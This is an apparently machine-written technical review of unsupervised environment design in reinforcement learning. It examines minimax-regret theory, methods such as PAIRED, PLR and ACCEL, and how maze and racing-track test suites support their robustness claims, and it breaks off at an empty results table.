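# How robustness claims are tested in automatic environment design for reinforcement learning

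## What environment design is and what it claims

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of training methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, receives observations, takes actions and collects a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward over an episode (the return). An agent trained in a single environment usually learns to handle little else, so researchers train agents on many variants of it. In UED, an algorithm called the teacher chooses or builds the variants based on how well the agent, called the student, performs. Proponents claim that the student then copes better with unfamiliar variants than an agent trained on random ones.

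*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and its standard example, a maze of 15×15 tiles. An outer ring of wall leaves 13×13 = 169 tiles for walls, a goal and the agent's starting position. The agent sees only a 5×5 patch of tiles and the direction it is facing. Its reward is 1 − 0.9·M/T if it reaches the goal at step M, out of at most T steps, and zero otherwise. The goal is usually out of sight, so the agent has to search and remember where it has been.

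One complete layout of such a maze is a level, written θ. The set of all layouts the training procedure can produce is the parameter space, Θ. The same scheme can describe other environments. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) describes terrain for four-legged robots by eight numbers between 0 and 1, which set properties such as slope, stair height and gap width.

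A person decides what Θ contains, and for the maze this choice has varied between papers. Dennis and colleagues let the teacher place up to 50 walls. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, ran their main experiments with 25 walls and gave the agent a 7×7 view. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) uses random levels with 0 to 60 walls. "The maze benchmark" therefore refers to several benchmarks, and only the 2022 version of Θ includes a layout with 55 walls.

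The baseline is domain randomization (DR), which draws every training level at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of how well the agent performs. Researchers mostly compare DR with UED by measuring zero-shot transfer. They stop training, put the agent into levels it has never seen, and count how often it reaches the goal.

### Regret

A teacher needs some measure of which levels are worth training on. Low return is a poor one. A teacher that earns reward for driving the student's return down can simply wall off the goal, and nobody learns anything from a maze with no way through. Regret avoids this. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the best return that any policy could get there, minus the return that π gets:

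Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U is the expected return. A maze with a walled-off goal has zero regret, because the best possible return is zero too. A maze that the agent already solves by the shortest route also has zero regret. What remains are levels on which some other policy would do better.

A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over all of Θ is as small as possible:

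π ∈ argmin over π of [ max over θ in Θ of Regret(π, θ) ].

Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951 for decisions where one cannot assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. Dennis and colleagues point out that the other ways of generating levels also correspond to older decision rules. Domain randomisation (DR) matches Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all cases as equally likely. The teacher that minimises return matches Abraham Wald's maximin, which judges a choice by its worst payoff. Choosing a teacher therefore means choosing what counts as a good policy when nobody knows which levels will turn up.

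A table in the appendix of their paper shows how much the choice matters, using the payoffs of six policies on five levels. A payoff of 75 or more counts as success and 0 counts as failure. The last column is calculated from the payoffs.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
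| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Policy A earns 75 on each of five levels. Policies B to F each earn 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four, so they average 80 and A ranks last by average return. A would not have the highest average under any other weighting of the levels either. B to F together average 80 on every level, so under any fixed distribution at least one of them earns 80 or more. Minimax regret selects A because A has the smallest worst-case regret.

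### How the methods choose levels

PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains three networks at once. A generator builds levels, and two students, the protagonist and the antagonist, play them. The protagonist is the agent the method is meant to produce, and its performance is measured against the antagonist's.

1. The generator places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, one at a time. A wall on an occupied tile has no effect, so the maze can end up with fewer.
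2. Both students play the finished maze several times.
3. The antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return gives an estimate of the protagonist's regret.
4. Training rewards the generator and the antagonist for a large difference and the protagonist for a small one. (In some versions both students simply train on the maze's own reward.)

An unsolvable maze gives the generator no reward, because the protagonist and the antagonist both score zero. Because speed is also rewarded, the antagonist scores higher in a short maze than in a long one, so the difference between their scores is largest on the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Once the protagonist has learned that maze, the difference shrinks and the generator has to move on to harder ones, which can produce a curriculum without anyone designing it by hand.

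Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) draws random mazes, as DR does, instead of learning a generator. It keeps a store of mazes with high scores (4,000 of them in the maze experiments of Jiang and colleagues), where the score is a rough stand-in for regret. Before each episode, with probability p (0.5 in those experiments), PLR replays a stored level, favouring levels that have high scores or have not been played recently. Otherwise it draws a new one. In both cases the agent learns from the level, and PLR updates the level's score. Once the store is full, a new level enters only if it scores higher than the stored level least likely to be replayed.

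Robust PLR, written PLR⊥, differs from PLR in that the agent learns only from replayed levels. It still plays new random levels, but only so that they can be scored. At p = 0.5 this discards half the training data, which Jiang and colleagues describe as counterintuitive.

ACCEL, from the 2022 paper, adds editing to PLR⊥. After the agent has trained on a replayed level, the program makes a few random changes to it by adding or removing walls or moving the goal. The agent then plays the edited level without learning from it, and the program stores the level if its estimated regret is high. In the maze experiments, ACCEL starts with empty rooms, and difficulty builds up over successive edits. The method relies on the assumption that regret changes smoothly across Θ, so that the neighbours of a high-regret level tend to have high regret too. This assumption can fail in a maze, where a single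 added wall may block the only route to the goal.

Sampling For Learnability (SFL), a method from 2024, replaces regret with a learnability score. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe this score as q(1 − q), where q is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level. The score peaks at 0.25 for a level that the agent solves half the time and falls to zero for levels it always or never solves. A solvable maze that the agent never solves therefore has high regret but zero learnability.

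| Method | Source of new levels | Does the agent learn on new levels? | Score for choosing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | Random | Yes | None |
| PAIRED | Learned generator | Yes | Return gap between two students |
| PLR | Random | Yes | Estimated regret |
| PLR⊥ | Random | No | Estimated regret |
| ACCEL | Random or very simple levels, plus edits | No | Estimated regret |
| SFL | Random | Usually on some | Learnability, q(1 − q) |

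### The theorems and their conditions

The theory treats training as a game and concerns its Nash equilibria, the states in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the protagonist, antagonist and generator in PAIRED are at a Nash equilibrium, and the antagonist and generator together form a best response to the protagonist, then the protagonist plays a minimax regret policy. The proof merges the antagonist and generator into a single player. This leaves a two-player game with regret as the payoff, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the classical minimax theorem applies.

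Without the condition about the joint best response, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is bad. They also tried two variants of PAIRED in which the antagonist and generator could not coordinate, and both transferred worse than the original.

For replay methods, Jiang and colleagues analyse a game with two teachers, one that replays high-regret levels and one that draws random levels. At an equilibrium of this game, plain PLR comes within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best achievable worst-case regret, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns and p is the probability of replay. With maze returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, that margin equals 1 (own calculation). Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for the settings in their own maze experiments.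 They also construct an example with p = 0.5 in which the student's worst-case regret can approach three quarters of the return range, although one half was achievable. PLR⊥ eliminates the margin by removing the random teacher's influence on the policy, so the student plays a minimax regret policy at equilibrium. The same result holds for ACCEL.

A further theorem by Dennis and colleagues gives two conditions under which every minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. First, every achievable reward must count as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the spread within either class. Second, some single policy must succeed on every solvable level. That policy can lose only the spread within a class, so its regret is smaller than the gap on every level. A policy that fails a solvable level has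 regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot minimise the maximum regret.

The maze does not satisfy these conditions. Under the reward 1 − 0.9·M/T, successes earn from 0.1 to almost 1 and failure earns 0, so the spread among successes is about 0.9, while the gap between failure and the slowest success is 0.1. Jiang and colleagues use 1 − M/T, under which a success at the last possible step earns the same as a failure. This mismatch could change what the policy does. With the first reward and a limit of 250 steps, giving up on a maze whose best route takes 100 steps gives a regret of 0.64, and taking 200 steps in a maze that needs 10 gives a regret of 0.68 (own calculation). Minimising the largest regret can therefore favour a policy that abandons a long maze if that saves it from being very slow in a short one. A flat reward of 1 for reaching the goal would restore the conditions,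 but it would remove the speed incentive that PAIRED's curriculum relies on.

Randomness is another complication. Suppose an agent picks one of policies B to F in the payoff table above at the start of each episode, with equal probability. It earns 80 on average on every level, so its largest regret is 20, against 25 for policy A (own calculation). If such lotteries are allowed, this one replaces A as the minimax regret policy, even though it fails a fifth of its episodes on every level. The claim that a minimax regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible therefore holds only for agents that do not randomise. Monette and colleagues note that the original analysis assumes a finite set of deterministic policies, whereas PAIRED in practice trains a neural network that picks its actions partly at random.

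### What the guarantee leaves out

All of this holds at an equilibrium, and nobody has shown that these methods reach one. Jiang and colleagues state that they offer no guarantee of convergence, and Monette and colleagues argue that PAIRED is unlikely to converge. When the players are described by their network weights, the objective is neither convex for the student nor concave for the generator, so the minimax theorem, on which the PAIRED proof depends, no longer applies. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes the same difficulty in practice: the student learns from the current levels and its behaviour determines the next ones, so the learning problem keeps changing during training.

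Monette and colleagues offer a method with a convergence proof. Their teacher assigns probabilities to a finite set of levels, and a bonus for spreading those probabilities out makes the teacher's half of the problem well behaved. They prove that the method converges to an approximate first-order equilibrium, a point from which neither the teacher nor the student can improve much by a small step along its gradient. This is a much weaker guarantee than reaching a minimax regret policy, since a student at such a point may have a far better policy that small steps do not reach. The version they use in experiments also drops some of the proof's assumptions, because keeping them made the agents worse.

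The theorems also assume that the teacher maximises true regret. Computing true regret requires the optimal policy for every level, which is generally unavailable, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes. Working systems therefore estimate regret instead. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem grows with the size of the environment.

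The guarantee also does not cover levels outside Θ. Jiang and colleagues write that one cannot expect robust transfer if the levels in Θ do not resemble the target closely enough, and that choosing Θ well for a given target can be hard.

Even a perfect equilibrium can leave the agent with a poor policy. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Θ contains ordinary mazes and two T-shaped corridors. The corridors look identical to the agent, but the goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. The reward is 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the wrong one. The agent can do no better than guess, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1 that training cannot reduce. Failing an ordinary maze gives a regret of at most 0.9, so a teacher that maximises regret will eventually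 sample each corridor half the time and never sample the mazes. An agent that fails every maze still counts as a minimax regret policy, because 0.9 is below the unavoidable regret of 1.

Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation, and they observed learning stall in experiments that gave the teacher exact regret. Their remedy holds the agent's behaviour fixed on the levels with the highest regret, then solves the game again on the rest. How much stagnation matters elsewhere depends on whether Θ contains levels that the agent cannot tell apart but that require different actions. They consider this likely in larger and more varied environments.

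### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

Papers on UED often describe their test levels as out of distribution (OOD). The phrase covers three situations, and the theory applies differently to each.

Some test levels lie outside Θ. Jiang and colleagues train a simulated car on tracks defined by twelve control points, then test it on copies of Formula One circuits, which twelve points cannot reproduce. The minimax regret theorem does not apply to such levels. If the agent does well on them, it must be because the training levels happened to teach it something that carries over.

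Other levels belong to Θ but almost never come up at random. There are about 5 × 10²⁹ ways to put 25 walls on 169 tiles (own calculation), and only a tiny fraction of them look like rooms and corridors. One example is Four Rooms, one of the original test mazes, which Dennis and colleagues describe as within the distribution, with an ordinary number of walls in an unlikely arrangement. A minimax regret policy has to cope with these levels because it minimizes worst-case regret over all of Θ, whereas a DR policy can neglect them. If the theory holds in practice, the difference between the two policies should show on these levels.

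The last group consists of levels that are only larger or denser than the training levels. Dennis and colleagues include tests that change only the number of scattered walls, and they expected every method to solve these easily. The 2022 paper takes agents trained on 15×15 mazes and tests them in a 51×51 maze, with episodes of more than 5,000 steps. That maze is also outside Θ, since grid size was not a free parameter, but an agent with a small window sees much the same local patterns in a big maze as in a small one. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a rule that works at any size in a maze whose walls are all connected. The test is demanding mainly because the agent must behave consistently over a long episode.

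Labyrinth, a spiral that the agent must follow to its centre, is harder to classify. It has the same 15×15 grid as the training mazes, so whether it belongs to Θ depends on its number of walls. A spiral with one-tile-wide corridors that fills the interior needs wall rings of roughly 40, 24 and 8 tiles, or about 70 in total after allowing for openings (own calculation). This exceeds the budgets of 25, 50 and 60, so such a spiral lies outside Θ in all three set-ups. With a larger budget, it would belong to Θ but almost never appear.

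### The claims to be tested

The theorems concern the largest regret over Θ at an equilibrium that nobody has verified. The experiments mostly report average solve rates or returns on at most a few dozen test levels. The field's claims about robustness therefore need evidence of their own, and they reduce to three statements.

The broadest claim is that unsupervised environment design (UED) beats domain randomization (DR) on unseen levels. Dennis and colleagues claimed this for PAIRED in 2020, and Jiang and colleagues claimed it for the replay methods a year later. The claim is imprecise because DR can mean training on any fixed distribution of levels. Gilewicz and colleagues trained some robots without a teacher on random terrain that was uniformly easy. On random test terrain, these robots were in the leading group for three of the five models, while robots trained on the full range of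 random terrain were in it for none.

The next claim is that PLR⊥ beats PLR, meaning that an agent generalises better when it learns from less data. In 2021, both theory and experiment seemed to support this. But by 2025, Monette and colleagues had reported that PLR and SFL tend to work best when the agent also trains on some unfiltered random levels, which PLR⊥ excludes from training.

The claim closest to the theory is that regret-based training improves the worst case. To support it, Jiang and colleagues took each agent's lowest return in ten attempts at each Formula One circuit and averaged it over ten training runs. This average tended to be higher for PLR⊥ than for the other methods. They read this as further evidence for the minimax regret property, but the circuits lie outside Θ, where that property guarantees nothing. A direct test would search Θ for the levels on which each agent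 does worst.

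## Hand-designed mazes as the test

The early papers tested agents on a few hand-drawn mazes that were kept out of training. Using this fixed set of test levels, called a holdout suite, was simpler than searching through Θ. The suite started with three difficult layouts in 2020, and later papers extended it to eight and then to twelve.

### The mazes

Dennis and colleagues used Sixteen Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze as their hard navigation tests. Jiang and colleagues kept all three and reported results on five more.

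| Maze | Layout | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen Rooms | Small rooms joined by doorways | Pass through up to 16 rooms to find the goal |
| Sixteen Rooms 2 | A variant of Sixteen Rooms | The same |
| Labyrinth | A spiral | Keep to one long, winding path |
| Labyrinth 2 | Labyrinth, rotated | The same, facing other directions |
| Maze | Corridors that fork like a binary tree | Back out of dead ends and try another branch |
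| Maze 2 | Another binary-tree maze | The same |
| PerfectMaze | A new random maze at every attempt, with a single route between any two points | Explore an unfamiliar maze, dead ends included |
| LargeCorridor | Several corridors, with the goal at the end of a random one | Check one corridor, return, and check the next |

Only PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor change between attempts. The other six mazes have fixed layouts, so attempts differ only because the agent picks its actions partly at random. An agent that has settled into a way of moving therefore tends to solve such a maze nearly always or nearly never. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) reports results consistent with this. Its five runs of DR solve Labyrinth 45% of the time on average, with a standard error of 23 percentage points. That is close to the largest standard error possible for five scores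 between 0 and 100%, so most of the runs must have scored near one end or the other (own calculation). A hundred attempts at a fixed maze therefore give little more information than one pass or fail per training run.

### PAIRED in 2020

Dennis and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and gave every agent ten trials per maze. PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%, while DR agents never solved either. Agents whose teacher minimised their return solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and Maze in none. DR also transferred well to the two easy tests with scattered walls, so PAIRED's advantage appeared only in long, structured layouts.

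Their explanation is that PAIRED's generator had learned to build corridors, so the small patch the agent could see during training often looked like the inside of a maze, although nobody had programmed the generator to make mazes.

The percentages come from only a few independent runs. Eighteen per cent of 50 trials is nine successes, which could come from one run that almost always solved Maze or from five runs that each solved it about twice. If the all-or-nothing pattern of the later results also held in 2020, most PAIRED runs never learned to solve Maze.

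### Eight mazes in 2021

Jiang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with ten runs per method and 250 million training steps. They also tested REPAIRED, which adds level replay to PAIRED. Both of its students train only on stored levels with high estimated regret. The table gives the mean scores, most of which have standard errors of about 0.1.

| Maze | DR | PAIRED | REPAIRED | PLR | PLR⊥ | PLR⊥ after 500M steps |
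|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen Rooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Sixteen Rooms 2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Labyrinth 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Maze 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
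| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

These numbers are probably solve rates, although the caption labels them returns. With a reward of 1 − M/T and a limit of 250 steps, the agent would have to cross Sixteen Rooms in 12 steps or fewer to get a return that rounds to 1.0 (own calculation).

PLR⊥ averages 0.6 against 0.4 for DR, which supports the claim that UED beats DR on unseen levels. PAIRED's results a year after its debut contradict that claim, since it averaged half of DR's score and beat DR only on Labyrinth and Maze 2, by 0.1 on each. Adding replay brought PAIRED level with DR. The paper that introduced PAIRED and the later one differ in training length, how far the agent can see and the number of training walls, and the number of walls alone can change the ranking.

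The evidence that PLR⊥ beats plain PLR is weaker than the means suggest. After 250 million steps, PLR⊥ averages 0.6 and PLR averages 0.5, each with a standard error of 0.1. Jiang and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage (p < 0.05) only after giving both methods the same number of updates, which took PLR⊥ 500 million steps because it learns from only half of its experience. That comparison is fair, and PLR⊥ is better, if updating the network takes much more compute than simulating the maze. If simulation is the bottleneck, the results on these mazes don't establish which method is better.

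### Tuning on the test mazes

Jiang and colleagues chose the settings for every method in the table based on average return over three seeds on Sixteen Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze. All three mazes are also among the eight in the results.

Choosing settings on test levels is a general problem in machine learning, and it inflates scores in two ways. The first is luck. If 24 settings are equally good and the measured average for each has a standard error of 0.1, the setting that looks best will overstate its quality by about 0.2 on average (own calculation). Fresh training runs remove this error. The second is a fit to particular levels. A setting may suit the spiral maze used in the test without being any better elsewhere, and only different test levels can reveal this, because the setting will keep doing well on that spiral when training is repeated.

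For PLR, Jiang and colleagues list two replay rates, three store sizes, two temperatures (which control how strongly replay favours the top-scoring levels) and two scoring rules, so their search covered 24 settings if they tried every combination. DR has none of these settings, so it had fewer chances to score well on the three mazes. For PLR⊥, they reused the settings chosen for PLR, except the scoring rule, which they tuned separately.

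The averages below are a rough check, calculated for this report from the published table. They exclude first the mazes used for tuning, and then the variants of those mazes as well.

| Mazes counted | DR | PAIRED | PLR | PLR⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| The three used for tuning | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| The other five | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor only | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

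PLR⊥ still outscores DR, 0.62 to 0.38, when the three tuning mazes are excluded, so tuning does not explain its advantage. Only PAIRED's score drops, from 0.33 on the tuning mazes to 0.12 on the others.

The five remaining mazes are a weaker control than they seem, because three of them resemble mazes used for tuning. Labyrinth 2 is a rotated copy of Labyrinth, so settings that suit one will probably suit the other, and Maze 2 and Sixteen Rooms 2 are also similar to tuning mazes. On the other two mazes, PLR⊥ averages 0.7 and DR 0.5. The methods' scores on LargeCorridor are within a standard error of each other, so nearly all the evidence from mazes unlike those used for tuning comes from PerfectMaze, where PLR⊥ scores 0.6 and DR 0.3. PerfectMaze is at least the better kind of test, because it generates a new layout for every attempt.

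Dennis and colleagues had been more careful a year earlier. They compared settings on a separate set of validation levels: a different maze, a different labyrinth, a layout with nine rooms, and scattered mazes with 5 and 40 walls. The test layouts were not used for training or tuning, although layouts of the same types were.

Even if every paper tunes its method on separate validation levels, the field as a whole can still end up tuning on the test mazes. Once a suite is public, everyone can see which ideas raise its scores, and those results can guide the design of the next method. For example, the 2022 experiments that compare ACCEL with and without its editing step use eleven mazes from the suite.

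### Twelve mazes and two very large ones

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* added a third binary-tree maze, a smaller corridor test and two existing layouts, Four Rooms and Simple Crossing, to the suite. With five runs per method and 100 attempts per maze, ACCEL solved 90% of attempts when its training started from empty rooms and 88% when it started from random mazes. PLR⊥ solved 71% and DR 62%. Both versions of ACCEL were significantly better than PLR⊥.

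By 2022, PLR⊥'s lead over DR had shrunk. On the eight mazes from 2021, PLR⊥'s score rose from 0.63 to 0.67 and DR's from 0.38 to 0.55 (own calculation, counting the medium-sized PerfectMaze of 2022 as the same test). The test mazes had hardly changed, but the agents now trained on mazes with 0 to 60 walls instead of 25. A score on the suite therefore depends on the training levels as well as the method, so a score from one paper cannot serve as the baseline for another.

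The 2022 paper takes the PAIRED results in the same table from the 2021 experiments, but the numbers do not match those in the 2021 table. PAIRED scores 0.53 on Sixteen Rooms 2 and 0.32 on PerfectMaze in the 2022 table, but 0.0 on both in the 2021 table. The difference between return and solve rate is unlikely to explain this, since an agent that solved half its attempts would have a return near 0.0 only if it used nearly all of its time on each success. The numbers may come from another training set-up. Because of the mismatch, the PAIRED average of 0.39 in the 2022 table is not a reliable point of comparison.

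The main result for 2022 is an interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. By that measure, ACCEL's solve rate is close to 100% and PLR⊥'s is below 80%. The interquartile mean keeps a few unusual runs from distorting the average, but it is an odd choice for a claim about robustness because the discarded bottom quarter contains the mazes and runs where the agent failed. The version of ACCEL that starts from random mazes solved the original Maze in only 52% of attempts.

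On large PerfectMazes of 51×51 tiles, ACCEL solved 53% and PLR⊥ 25%, while the other methods failed. At 101×101 tiles, the two versions of ACCEL solved 8% and 7%, and PLR⊥ no longer outperformed DR, with both solving 4%.

### What a high score can mean

The first table lists the skills a person would use to solve these mazes, but an agent may solve them in another way. Jiang and colleagues noticed that their PLR⊥ agent roughly follows the wall on its right. The successful ACCEL agents similarly follow the wall on their left.

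An agent following the right-hand rule turns right if there is an opening on the right, otherwise goes straight on, otherwise turns left, and turns round if all three are blocked. In a maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall, this takes the agent along every corridor and back to the start. Dead ends need no special treatment, because following the wall leads the agent out. The agent doesn't need to remember where it has been. Its view includes the tiles beside it, so it can always see whether there is a wall on its right.

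The same rule then accounts for several of the skills in the suite, including backing out of dead ends in Maze, checking each arm of LargeCorridor and exploring a PerfectMaze. It also works for Labyrinth if the spiral is joined to the outer wall. An agent can therefore score well on most of the suite without a map, memory or planning.

The rule fails when a wall stands apart from the others, because an agent that follows it will circle it forever. Doorways can cut the walls of Sixteen Rooms into separate pieces like this. A wall-follower can also run out of time in a PerfectMaze on the 15×15 grid, where the limit is 250 steps, if the goal lies near the end of its circuit. That maze has 49 cells if corridors and walls are one tile thick, and a full circuit takes 192 forward steps plus turns. In the 51×51 version, a full circuit takes at most 4,992 steps, even with two turns at every cell,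 which is within the limit of more than 5,000 (own calculation). A perfect wall-follower would solve every one of those mazes, so ACCEL's 53% means that its agents applied the rule imperfectly or that only some of the runs had learned it.

The scores for individual mazes fit this reading. The next table separates mazes with long winding corridors (the labyrinths, the binary-tree mazes and PerfectMaze) from those with rooms, crossings or separate corridors. I chose this grouping after seeing the results.

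| Group of mazes | DR, 2021 | PLR⊥, 2021 | DR, 2022 | PLR⊥, 2022 | ACCEL from empty rooms, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winding corridors | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Rooms, crossings and separate corridors | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

In 2021, PLR⊥ outperformed DR only on the winding mazes and tied with it on the others (own calculation). In 2022, its lead was 0.13 on the winding mazes and 0.04 on the rest. ACCEL improved on both groups, but about twice as much on the winding mazes. The version of ACCEL that started from empty rooms solved Labyrinth 2 and Maze 2 every time, but it solved Four Rooms, which looks easy to a person, in only 72% of attempts, compared with 77% for DR.

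Wall-following is still a sensible policy wherever the walls connect. The agents discovered it without instruction, and it carried over to mazes more than ten times the area of any training maze. But it does not show that the agents have general skill at navigation. Mazes with detached walls, and a goal that the agent cannot see from the outer wall, would help to distinguish wall-following from that broader skill.

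### Are the mazes arbitrary?

A few researchers drew these mazes, and another group might have drawn different ones and got a different result. Based on the table above, a suite made only of rooms and separate corridors would have shown no difference between PLR⊥ and DR in 2021, while one made only of spirals and forking corridors would have shown a difference of 0.4, and neither suite is an obviously wrong choice.

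The objection also affects the statistics. An average over mazes weights each one equally, so adding a rotated copy of Labyrinth doubles the weight of spirals. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that ACCEL has an 80.2% probability of improvement over PLR⊥, defined as the chance that it does better on a new task from the same distribution. The twelve mazes were picked by hand rather than sampled from a distribution, so it is unclear what the new task would be.

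Hand-designed mazes can be defended as stand-ins for tasks people care about. Buildings have rooms, corridors and dead ends, and randomly placed walls almost never look like a building. A test on random levels would mostly measure performance on unstructured layouts, and it would favour domain randomisation (DR), which trains on that same distribution. On this view, a test should contain structure that random sampling misses, and someone has to choose that structure.

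The reply is a good defence of testing on designed mazes, but a weaker defence of the average score. A maze such as the 15×15 spiral matters only as a test of a skill, and if an agent can solve it by following walls, success is weaker evidence of that skill. Results for individual mazes are more informative than the mean. They show that agents trained with PLR⊥ learned to get through winding corridors that DR agents could not, but were no better at moving between rooms. Sampling test levels at random instead would give a number with a clear statistical meaning, but would lose the structure of the designed mazes.

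### The suite in newer work

Researchers were still using the suite in 2025. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, tested a method called CENIE on eight held-out mazes and on the 51×51 PerfectMaze. CENIE changes how a replay method chooses levels. It fits a statistical model, a mixture of Gaussian distributions, to the situations and actions that the agent has recently experienced. The novelty of a level is then

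Novelty(θ) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the situation-action pairs from the agent's attempt at the level and p is their density under the model. A level that leads the agent into unfamiliar situations gets a high score. CENIE gives novelty and estimated regret equal weight when it decides which level to replay.

Over five runs, adding CENIE to ACCEL improved the results on all eight mazes, and adding it to PLR⊥ improved them on seven. PLR⊥ alone solved the 51×51 maze less than 10% of the time. With CENIE, it solved the maze close to 50% of the time, about the same as ACCEL. CENIE made little difference to ACCEL in that maze.

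The figure of less than 10% is hard to reconcile with the 25% that PLR⊥ achieved on the same test in 2022. Teoh and colleagues trained for about 250 million steps, compared with about 330 million for PLR⊥ in the earlier experiments, and they describe a 5×5 view where the earlier agents had 7×7. Either difference could have lowered the score, as could chance, since each result comes from five runs. CENIE's gain is large against either baseline, but it falls from about 40 percentage points to about 25 if the 2022 PLR⊥ score is used.

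In another experiment, they removed regret altogether and let PLR⊥ choose levels by novelty alone. This version beat ordinary PLR⊥ on six of the eight mazes. The same change to ACCEL gave two wins, four losses and two ties. A method that never estimates regret has no minimax regret guarantee, yet it can score higher on these mazes than a method that does estimate it. High scores are therefore poor evidence that an agent has come close to a minimax regret policy. They are also compatible with the simpler explanation that any teacher will do if it exposes the agent to enough varied corridors.

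Some newer work no longer tests on the fixed suite. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, studied a teacher that may use only 50 environments to train each student. The teacher chooses the next training level using the student's scores on a small set of evaluation levels, ten in the maze experiments. They tested every method on the same separate set of randomly generated levels, and used neither set for training. This design avoids the overlap between tuning and testing that affected the 2021 table. Their method had the highest mean reward on the test mazes over five runs, ahead of ACCEL, PAIRED and DR.

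Li and colleagues had ChatGPT generate mazes from descriptions of features such as size and structure, so what a typical maze looks like still depends on the choice of language model and prompts. Their agents also see only a 3×3 patch and train for 400,000 steps per student, compared with hundreds of millions in the earlier experiments. The results apply to short training runs and neither confirm nor overturn the older rankings on the hand-designed mazes.

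## Racing tracks and walking terrain as the test

An agent in a maze gets no reward until it reaches the goal, and it can solve many of the hand-drawn layouts by following a wall. The field's other two early tests, a simulated car on a racing track and a two-legged robot walking over terrain, instead give reward at almost every step and require fine control of steering or joints. If a method leads on mazes, tracks and terrain, its lead is less likely to come from a quirk of mazes.

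### The racing test

Jiang and colleagues adapted CarRacing, a driving game seen from above. The agent receives a 96×96-pixel image of the area around the car and sets the steering, accelerator and brake. On a track with L segments, the agent gets a reward of 1000/L the first time it drives over each one and loses 0.1 at every time step, so a full lap earns 1,000 minus a small time penalty.

Each training track is a closed Bézier curve, a smooth loop shaped by twelve control points on a coarse grid. DR places the points at random, and PAIRED's generator chooses them one by one. Training lasts 5 million steps.

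The test, CarRacing-F1, consists of copies of 20 Formula One circuits, all outside Θ. *Generalization through Diversity* (2023) reports that the Singapore circuit has more than 20 control points. Episodes are also longer, with limits of 1,500 to 2,500 steps compared with 1,000 in training.

The real circuits resemble the random training tracks more than these differences suggest, because the car sees only the road around it. Jiang and colleagues note that random tracks sometimes contain hairpin bends and stretches of road running side by side, two of the difficulties of the real circuits. Much of the test is therefore handling familiar kinds of bend in a new order and for longer, much as the 51×51 maze repeated the local patterns of small mazes.

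### The results in 2021

Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and tested each agent ten times on every circuit. The first column of the table gives their published means. The other two columns are calculated from their results for individual circuits.

| Method | All 20 circuits, as published | 17 circuits not used for tuning | 3 circuits used for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
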